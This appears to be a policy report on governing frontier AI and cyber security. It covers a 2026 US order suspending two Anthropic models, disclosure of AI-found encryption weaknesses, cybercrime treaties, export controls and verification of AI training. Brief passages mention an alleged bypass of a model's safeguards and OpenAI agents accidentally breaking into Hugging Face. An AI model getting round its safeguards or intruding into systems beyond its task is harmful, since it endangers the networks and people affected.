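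The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, as Dasgupta (2026) explains. It also uses these regulations to license advanced chips. They let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did to Nvidia in April 2025 over sales of a chip to China. The regulations can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which helps explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

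Applying export law to a hosted model is more questionable, because a customer receives only the model's answers. In June the department itself was still advising that a company renting out computing power exported nothing. Anthropic obeyed the order without waiting for a court to rule on this, so it remains unclear how far the power extends.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic did object to the government's reasons. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. Anthropic argued that if this was enough to recall a model, no leading company could release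 a new one.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and defending Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. It had also warned that the model could cause serious damage without its safeguards, so officials had reason to worry about a way around them. Its complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because a company that receives no written reasons cannot correct an official's mistake or quickly fix a real weakness. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

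American organisations got their access back first. Some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, never lost access to the older preview. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). On 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Bloomberg reports that even then it was uncertain whether foreign institutions could use Mythos.

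### What the EU gained by bargaining as a bloc

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was one of those foreign institutions. After lobbying by the EU, Anthropic offered it access in late May, and the two sides began negotiating what kind and how much. The June order cut ENISA off before the negotiations had finished. On 10 September the European Commission announced that the agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. But ENISA would not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

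Bargaining together probably helped the smaller members most. Only one of the eight national agencies that Politico approached in April confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and Latvia or Malta would probably have struggled to get the model alone. As the single tester, ENISA could also warn all 27 governments about what it found.

But ENISA began about five months after AISI had tested the preview. A delay that long can use up most of the time defenders have before attackers can download an open-weight model of similar ability.

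The EU had another chance to bargain in June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. According to Reiners (2026), *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, France had held up membership until the EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip export controls. Those controls matter to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines advanced chipmakers depend on. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get one.

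These results suggest that a bloc bargains best when its members control something the other side needs. Washington had reason to give way on ASML's exports because it cannot stop them without European help, but it did not need Europe's permission to restrict Mythos. The EU could have refused to join Pax Silica until it got a promise on models, but it signed without one. The G7 discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, but Reiners wrote in October that American controls had only tightened since.

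Britain's AISI got early access in April because of its expertise, but it had no right to the next version. It was also left out of Mythos 5.1, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment.

### The encryption weaknesses

In December the dispute moved from access to a model to access to a discovery that models had helped make. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the software's code will not remove them. System owners have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is also meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the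 new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat to the public.

The companies had told the US government long before. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They told CAISI, the government's testing centre for AI, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American networks. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

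British officials learned of the discovery before the public did. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, told reporters that the agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but would not name them. He said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

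| When | Who learned | From whom | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | NSA and CAISI | The companies, in private | Fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption |
| Date undisclosed | Britain's NCSC | Its American partner, through classified channels | A valid discovery affecting algorithms in use |
| 2 December | The public | The NSA | AI companies had found weaknesses in some current systems |
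| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI | Which two companies had found them, but still no algorithms or methods |

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Anthropic had been far more open in July, when the weaknesses it found did not affect any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

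Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish once a fix is available. A mathematical method has no single maker to tell, and people in every country use it. The companies therefore had to choose whom to inform. They told their own government, which then decided what to tell its allies.

The administration also asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI kept testing after officials asked them to stop expanding the work. In their statement, they defended such tests as giving defenders more time and added that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If they did keep testing, the government's control depended heavily on the companies' consent.

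### Governments outside the circle

Most European officials seem to have learned of the discovery from the NSA's public warning. They had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised by the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo (2026). Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, told Politico that he expected Europe to receive crucial information late. The heads of European intelligence services held an emergency meeting, according to *"L'IA può indebolire la crittografia", summit di emergenza* from the Italian broadcaster TGCOM24.

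The lack of detail also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) presented that research as the background to the warning, and Whitehouse had to explain that the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark". The mistake could have led companies to delay adopting the new standards in the belief that they were broken.

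Late notice matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. Upgrading the encryption protects only messages sent afterward. A government that heard in the summer could have moved its most sensitive traffic to safer methods several months before one that heard in December.

Not knowing the details matters less than it might seem, however, because the remedy is to adopt post-quantum encryption whichever older algorithm turns out to be weak. The American standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. He also thought the discovery fell within the scenarios the NCSC had been considering, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

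Governments without access lacked a way to judge how quickly to act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain and the EU both expect their most important systems to move by the end of 2030, and neither immediately changed its timetable. Officials in Brussels cannot tell whether the companies are moving sooner because they know something governments don't, or only because young technology companies can replace their software faster than hospitals and ministries can.

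The EU could still make system owners upgrade their encryption without knowing the details of a code-breaking advance. According to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, the Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November that would let it set binding deadlines if code-breaking advanced or member states fell behind. The Act may prove more useful to Europe's defences than ENISA's access to one version of Mythos, but the European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it. Germany's BSI warned that further advances could shorten the present deadlines considerably.

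### Speed and secrecy

Supporters of control by the country where a model is built can point to the speed of the June order. Commerce officials sent a letter at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, and the models were offline that night. The EU needed more than three months to get from an offer of access to a working test, and no UN body has the power to order a shutdown or arrange such a test. If an AI company discovers that its model is helping people to attack power stations, a government with direct authority over the company is clearly the right body to contact.

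The June order is weaker evidence that the power was used well. Officials have not shown publicly that the order prevented an attack, and they withdrew it within three weeks. While it was in force, ENISA and other defenders lost access to a tool for finding flaws before criminals did. Criminals lost access too, but according to Anthropic, they could have found the flaws shown in the demonstration with other public models.

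The evidence on secrecy is stronger. The encryption discovery stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei, but word of the PHP flaws leaked in October, before the repair was ready. Each additional government told would have added officials who might talk and computers that spies might break into. An early leak could also have shown a hostile state where to look, even if it didn't reveal the method.

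VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for such dangers. In August its deputy director wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. VandeHei reports that the administration has since rejected or held back several unreleased models and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

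If his account is right, other countries may be safer because of American decisions they never heard about. But they cannot check whether the reviewers stopped a dangerous model or merely delayed a harmless one. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because the same weakness can expose both the American messages it protects and the foreign ones it wants to read. It reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for about five years and used it for spying. Hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, and a month later other attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Nobody has shown that the agency is exploiting this year's discoveries, but a foreign government would be unwise to assume that it never will.

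Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, VandeHei writes. Limiting how many governments have access to that work does not help if security is weakest at the companies themselves.

### The incentive to find another supplier

The June shutdown alarmed countries that use American models. Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) puts the critics' case in its title. Reiners thinks the fear of a "kill switch" is exaggerated. He argues that officials responded hastily to an alleged bypass by using export controls, the only tool they had, and that a White House trying to coerce its allies would not start by making America's most profitable companies shut off their services. He is probably right about the motive, but ENISA lost access regardless, so customers planning for the next emergency have to consider the US government's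 powers as well as its intentions.

Reiners accepts that the fear is affecting policy anyway. The EU and Canada are looking at ways to strengthen their bargaining position and at alternatives to American AI. Chinese open-weight models are another option, because they are much cheaper to run and no government can switch them off. The Trump administration applied similar reasoning to chips in 2025, when it relaxed limits on Nvidia's sales to China because it thought a shortage would send Chinese buyers to Nvidia's Chinese rival, Huawei.

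So far there is better evidence of intentions than of actual change. Chinese models were already popular because of their low price, and nobody has measured how many customers left American ones because of the June order. Building a European equivalent of Mythos would take years and enormous computing power. A government could adopt an open-weight model much sooner, but would usually get weaker defences than the best hosted model could provide.

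The United States would lose influence too, since neither Anthropic nor Washington can control a Chinese model running on a customer's own computers. Each customer that switches for fear of being cut off makes the next American order a little less effective.

Reiners wants the United States to guarantee European access to American AI. It might be easier to get the United States to agree in advance on a short list of foreign defence agencies, such as ENISA and the BSI, that would keep their access during an emergency order unless they were the source of the problem. With such a list, Anthropic would have known on 12 June which foreign users it could leave connected. The Commerce Department would have to vet the agencies beforehand, but it could still cut off everyone else the same evening.

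## Whether rules agreed by a few states spread

Supporters of regional and small-group agreements expect other countries to join once the first members have shown that the rules work. Supporters of global rules expect countries that had no part in the drafting to reject the agreement and write a rival one, leaving two blocs. Governments have tried both routes in cyber security for 25 years, so both predictions can be checked against that record.

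The usual account of how rules spread comes from a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. A few promoters persuade some governments to accept a norm. Once enough important states have accepted it, others follow more readily, and in time compliance becomes a habit. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) applies this account to military AI and warns of "norm signalling", in which a state adopts a rule for its reputation and changes nothing. Signatures alone are therefore weak evidence that a rule has spread, and it is better to look for changes in national law.

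### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States had helped negotiate it. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) describes three main duties. Each party must make it a crime to break into computers, to interfere with data or systems, and to use computers for fraud or child pornography. It must give its police powers to secure electronic evidence of any crime. It must also help other parties' investigators, including by running a contact point available 24 hours a day.

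Suppose criminals use a model hosted in the United States to break into a hospital's computers in Brazil. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so Brazilian police can ask the American contact point to have the provider preserve the account's records for at least 60 days while a formal request for them goes through slower legal channels. This may help catch the attackers, but it doesn't stop the attack. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have records to preserve.

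The convention does not mention AI, but it still covers a person who orders an agent to break into a computer system. Accidental break-ins are harder to prosecute because the convention does not require parties to punish unintentional access. A prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face.

### How far it has spread

The United States became the first party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime from outside the Council of Europe in 2006, according to the Council's *Milestones*. By July 2026 the convention had 82 parties, including Japan, Nigeria, Brazil and Fiji. Kazakhstan, an ally of Russia, submitted its ratification in October, the Kazakh outlet lifenews.kz reports.

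The convention has also influenced countries that never joined. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) counts how many states have laws that correspond to most of the convention's criminal provisions, and how many give their police the matching powers to secure evidence.

| Region (number of states) | Matching criminal law, January 2013 | Matching criminal law, December 2025 | Matching police powers, December 2025 | Parties, signatories and invited states, January 2013 | Parties, signatories and invited states, December 2025 |
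|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 6 | 34 | 27 | 3 | 18 |
| Americas (35) | 10 | 24 | 19 | 8 | 18 |
| Asia (42) | 13 | 21 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Europe (48) | 38 | 46 | 37 | 43 | 46 |
| Oceania (14) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| World (193) | 70 | 134 | 104 | 57 | 97 |

At the end of 2025 the convention had 81 parties, while 134 states had matching criminal law. At least 53 states had therefore written similar offences into their law without being bound to. The Council of Europe estimates that 164 states have used the convention as a guide or source.

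The organisation is assessing its own work here. It calls the survey cursory and warns that a matching law may not comply fully with the convention. Some countries would also have passed such laws anyway to deal with computer crime. But the growth in Africa, from 6 states to 34, is too large to dismiss, and training and the convention's admission procedure are plausible causes. By the Council of Europe's account, its cybercrime office in Bucharest has carried out about 2,700 training and support activities for some 140 countries. A country that did not take part in the original negotiations must also normally show that it has a suitable law, or at least a draft, before the existing parties agree to invite it to join.

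The treaty's provisions on police powers and cross-border access to data have spread less than its ban on hacking. Only 12 Asian states had the police powers it calls for at the end of 2025, one fewer than in 2018. A Second Additional Protocol, opened in 2022, would let investigators order a company in another country to hand over subscriber information without going through that country's government. Fifty-two states had signed it by June 2026, but only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect.

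### Who refused to join

Russia took part in the negotiations but then rejected the convention. The legal publication Lawfare attributes the rejection to one provision, Article 32(b), which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Russia thought this weakened a state's control over evidence on its territory.

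India shares that objection. It also considers the treaty discriminatory because India had no part in writing it, although Indian law now largely matches it, according to the research project EU Cyber Direct. Brazil once made a similar complaint, calling the treaty biased towards the West, but it began accession in December 2019 and is now a party. China has not joined.

Countries that join the Budapest Convention on cybercrime now can help write future protocols, but they must accept the original text as it stands. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) reports that some countries in the Global South saw the convention as European "in name and spirit", and that some former colonies thought it paid too little regard to sovereignty. Western governments encouraged these countries to join while resisting any universal treaty. This gave Russia an opportunity to propose one,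 and in 2017 it sent UN members a draft. Two years later the General Assembly voted to start negotiations, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions.

So the universalists' prediction was partly right, since a treaty written by a few states did provoke a rival.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The rival UN convention changed a great deal during almost five years of talks among more than 150 countries. Russia had asked for a replacement for the Budapest Convention, but the text that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024 is much closer to an extension of it. Its core offences closely follow Budapest's. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) explains that it also covers crimes that computers merely make easier, such as online fraud, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The convention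 has its own network of contact points and procedure for preserving data quickly.

Seventy-one states and the EU signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025. By November 2026 it had 95 signatories, more than the Budapest Convention's 82 parties, but signing only signals an intention to join. Three states, including Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, had ratified it, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The slow start proves little, because the Budapest Convention had only two ratifications after its first year. However, that convention needed only five to take effect, and its drafters could set the number that low because the treaty was useful even to a handful of neighbours.

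The United States has not signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and Japan, India, Israel and New Zealand did not sign it in Hanoi, Just Security reports. Canada signed in the summer of 2026. For most governments, joining either the UN convention or the Budapest Convention is no obstacle to joining the other. Britain, France and Australia are parties to the Budapest Convention and have signed the UN convention. Azerbaijan is a party to the Budapest Convention and has ratified the UN convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

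Critics of the UN Cybercrime Convention mainly worry about how authoritarian governments will use it. A state can ask for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for a critic's emails and require that the request stay secret. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, warns that governments may lengthen sentences for speech offences so that they qualify. It cites a Malaysian bill that sets sentences of up to seven years for certain manipulated content, which could include satire. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* adds that the treaty leaves key terms vague and sets a high threshold for refusing to cooperate. A government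 may refuse if it has substantial grounds to think a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but it doesn't have to.

Some of this criticism also applies to the Budapest Convention, because its parties share evidence of any crime, including those punishable by less than four years in prison. The convention relies more on choosing its members, but this has limits, since Malaysia, the country with the seven-year bill, has been invited to join.

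Members of the UN cybercrime treaty are already arguing about expanding it. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules for their future meetings, mainly because they disagreed about the role of outside organisations. China and Russia nevertheless proposed a supplementary protocol that would add more crimes (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). China wants to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Russia's list includes the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences involving "historical content". The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before any offence is added.

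That caution seems right for AI. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention already applies to crimes committed with new technology, so a new offence of hacking with AI would mostly duplicate the existing one. The Chinese and Russian proposals would do more to control what people publish than to stop agents from breaking into networks. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as another opportunity for Russia to promote control of information.

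### Wassenaar and the cost of a bad definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members include the United States, Russia, Japan, India and most EU countries, but not China or Israel. They set control lists by consensus. The lists aren't legally binding, so each member puts them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

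In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a computer's defences and then take data or run someone else's instructions. They wanted to control European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, which had sold spyware to repressive governments. The list covered the products used to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology used to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

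Security researchers saw the problem when the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the program to the software's maker. If the maker was abroad, sending the program could have counted as exporting intrusion technology, and the researcher might have had to wait for a licence while the flaw remained unfixed. Companies feared they would need licences to discuss a flaw with their own foreign staff. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

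The department dropped the proposal after hundreds of critical comments, and American officials reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States put its controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. The EU had applied the 2013 text since the end of 2014.

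The controls had some effect. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But governments that adopt the Wassenaar lists still decide for themselves which buyers to approve. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but bases its own controls on the lists. It licensed exports of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to governments that used it against journalists.

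Frontier models probably fall outside these controls, which apply to products "specially designed" for intrusion. A general-purpose model can find and exploit flaws, but its makers designed it for many other uses. Defenders, such as the researchers who found the PHP flaws, also need these models, so members could repeat the mistake of 2013 if they widened the definition to include them. Changing the list also requires Russia's consent, which has been hard to get on many subjects since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

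### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France tried a looser approach to the same trade. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process and invited governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss commercial hacking tools and services. The process covers spyware, people who sell undisclosed software flaws, and companies that break into networks for clients.

In April 2025 more than twenty states endorsed a voluntary code of practice on commercial hacking tools in Paris. They agreed to control exports of the tools, put their own use under legal oversight, and favour responsible suppliers when buying. Governments can keep using the tools under the code. Most of the states are European, but Ghana, Japan and South Korea also joined. Israel, where several of the best-known suppliers have their headquarters, did not endorse the code.

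It is hard to point to a sale that the code has prevented. The toughest action against the industry came earlier, in November 2021, when the United States, acting alone, restricted American exports to NSO Group. Within weeks, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37. The code may still help a ministry write its first policy on buying such tools. But neither the governments that abuse spyware nor the countries that profit most from selling it had any reason to endorse the code.

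The export controls and the code for responsible buyers both work by monitoring a fairly small number of specialised suppliers. AI weakens both schemes because a customer who can get an open-weight model to write the attack has less need of a supplier, and neither scheme would detect this.

### Contact points and hotlines

Confidence-building measures have spread more smoothly than either of these. The OSCE agreed on 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and had 16 by 2016. Members exchange views on threats, explain how their national agencies work and name officials others can call during an incident. The Organization of American States set up a working group in 2017, and its members began by sharing their national cyber policies and naming contact points. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which includes the United States, China, Russia and both Koreas as well as ASEAN's members, agreed on a similar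 directory of contacts. UN members started a worldwide directory in May 2024.

These bodies copied from each other with little argument because the measures required so little of governments. Naming a contact does not oblige a government to admit anything, and even enemies benefit from knowing whom to call. Russia pressed to improve the contact directory at a UN session in July 2026 while quarrelling with the West over almost everything else, according to a Russian account carried by namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

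The norms of state behaviour in cyberspace spread from the UN to the regions. In 2015, UN experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under three of them, states should not attack critical infrastructure in peacetime, attack each other's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber attacks. The General Assembly endorsed the norms without a vote. In 2018 ASEAN became the first regional organisation to subscribe to them in principle, and it has since worked on a plan to implement them.

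Nearly every state has accepted these norms, but several of the most powerful have apparently broken them. Russian military hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine again in December 2016, a year after the General Assembly endorsed the norms. No government withdrew from them afterwards, but states have little reason to leave an agreement they can break without penalty.

### The Global Mechanism and the clash of October 2026

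The UN now has a permanent forum for discussing state behaviour, the Global Mechanism, which replaced a series of temporary groups under a 2025 General Assembly resolution. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* explains that its full title is more than twenty words long because diplomats merged a Russian proposal with a French one. The mechanism covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and training, and decides by consensus.

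Members of the UN ICT security forum could not agree on procedure at first. When they met in March 2026, Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted all states to approve the people who would run the two working groups, according to CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles*. The meeting ended with no agreed agenda and no appointments. *From launch to delivery*, by the European think tank interface, traces this to two older disputes: whether to protect consensus or get things done, and whether to carry out the existing norms or write new ones.

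By the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had found people to lead the groups. Members adopted the agenda without objection, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Russia and several other countries wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted them to stay voluntary. Russia blocked some outside organisations from taking part, and European countries blocked some Russian ones. EU members accused Russia of cyber attacks, Russia called the charges fabricated, and the United States named Iran as a threat.

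In October, Russia took the argument to the General Assembly's First Committee with a draft resolution in favour of a binding cyber treaty. PressAfrik reports that France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it defended in the committee. Australia supported the critics, while Iran took a milder line. Russia replied that its wording was neutral and faithful to earlier UN work. The draft could not have created a treaty by itself, but it would have strengthened Russia's claim that the UN had accepted the goal of a treaty.

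Russia asks for binding limits on conduct it is itself accused of, partly because Russia and China define "information security" to include the content people see. A binding treaty could therefore justify censorship at home and complaints about foreign media and satellite internet. Western governments fear that result. They also conduct their own cyber operations, and a voluntary norm leaves them more freedom to do so.

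Frontier AI is now on the agenda of these talks, but no rules agreed there address it. In October 2025 the chair of the Global Mechanism's predecessor told the First Committee that states had for the first time identified AI security and commercially available intrusion tools as threats, according to a United Nations transcript. One of the two new groups, which deals with emerging threats and the effects of new technology, was due to hold its first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026).

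China complained at the July session that Western countries were discussing the abilities of the most advanced models among themselves, although those models could be used to attack or defend anyone. It also accused one state, clearly the United States, of building AI into its plans for offensive cyber operations. The first complaint is fair, given how late most European governments seem to have learned of the encryption weaknesses. But states are unlikely to share such secrets in a forum where Russia, Iran and the United States must all agree.

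### Size or subject

The size of the forum has not decided which rules spread. Simple cooperation has spread from small groups to large ones: contact points spread in regional bodies and then at the UN, and definitions of computer crime went from a European treaty into a global one. But binding limits on what states themselves do in foreign networks have not taken hold in the OSCE, ASEAN, the Organization of American States or the UN.

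The best test of whether such rules spread is a deal between two states, the United States and China. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Within two months the G20 had adopted the same rule. The security company FireEye then reported far fewer Chinese intrusions into American and other foreign companies, although the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The rule was also narrow. It left both governments free to spy on each other's ministries and armies, and neither would have agreed to it otherwise.

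How far these rules spread therefore depends mostly on what they restrict. Governments can outlaw criminal hacking without giving up anything they want to do themselves, and they gain help from foreign police. If they limit their own hackers, they lose intelligence and perhaps a weapon, while their rivals may cheat undetected. Wassenaar and Pall Mall are intermediate cases because they regulate companies, some of whose customers are the governments that write the rules.

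The number of members has a smaller effect, mainly on how soon a treaty comes into force and how much its members commit to. The Budapest Convention came into force with five members, while the UN treaty still needs 37 more ratifications. Because Budapest's parties could choose who joined, they could also attempt the Second Protocol, which would be very hard to agree among 193 states.

The first group's membership seems to matter more than its size. The 20 governments that wrote the UN norms included the main rivals, and no competing set of norms followed, though the norms were weak. The mostly Western states that wrote the Budapest Convention produced a stronger text, but it eventually prompted a rival treaty. A few like-minded countries that want a common definition of an AI incident, or a rule that developers must preserve their agents' records after a break-in, could therefore start without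 Russia and China. They would face less opposition later if they let India, Brazil and Kenya help with the drafting.

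## Whether compliance could be checked

Governments avoid limiting their own hackers partly because a rival could break the same limits undetected. Effective verification, meaning checks that the other parties are keeping an agreement, would ease that fear. It requires something observable, the right to inspect it, and enough time to react to what inspectors find.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check compliance for nuclear material in countries that accept its inspections. Plutonium is scarce and radioactive, and inspectors can weigh it. Treaties let them into the plants that handle it. Inspectors aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, has gone missing, because a state might turn it into a weapon within weeks.

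Military AI has no such arrangement. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) found that details of how states would carry out their commitments were "consistently missing". The US and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but it doesn't provide for checks either. Secrecy makes compliance harder to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, thinks an ideal scheme would show one side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. A cyber command has many such secrets, including its targets and the software flaws it has found but not disclosed.

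### What there is to see

Training a frontier model is the easiest activity to observe. The largest training run with a public estimate, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, which is 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Finishing such a run in 100 days would require about 145,000 Nvidia H100 chips operating at 40% efficiency. Newer models have probably needed more, since the computing used for leading runs has grown about fivefold a year.

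Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. The chipmaker AMD (2026) reported in July that one copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot's large open-weight model, fits on a single machine with eight AMD MI355X chips. AMD checked the copy's answers but did not publish how fast it ran. A service with many users would need far more chips, but one machine might be enough for an army that wanted to use a single copy to attack one network.

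Many capable models fall between these extremes. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, planned its main training around 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Task | Chips | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on Grok 4's scale in 100 days | 145,000 H100s | 145 megawatts | Huge buildings, cooling plant, new power lines |
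| Train A.X K2 in 70 days | 512 B200s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 MI355Xs | 15 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size can be recognised by its cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. One a tenth of the size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. These findings come from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

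Outsiders can already learn a lot about the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. But outsiders cannot tell from a site's size what it is used for, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inspectors therefore have to go inside a data centre to learn which it is doing.

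A training run that lasts 100 days gives inspectors time to stop it, even on day 60, whereas a thief with a fast connection can copy the finished weights in an afternoon. Inspectors enforcing a rule about training could also concentrate on a few dozen very large sites, while those enforcing a rule about running a model would have to reach every server room. Even the advantage in training will shrink if developers learn to get the same ability from fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s.

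### A weapon that changes after the inspection

Suppose an arms inspector visits a Ukrainian unit in March, reads the software on 50 Lupynis drones and confirms that each needs a pilot to pick its target. In April the manufacturer sends an update that lets the drones attack any vehicle they recognise. The drones already carry a network that recognises vehicles, so the change could be small. A technician installs the update in minutes, and the drones look the same as before.

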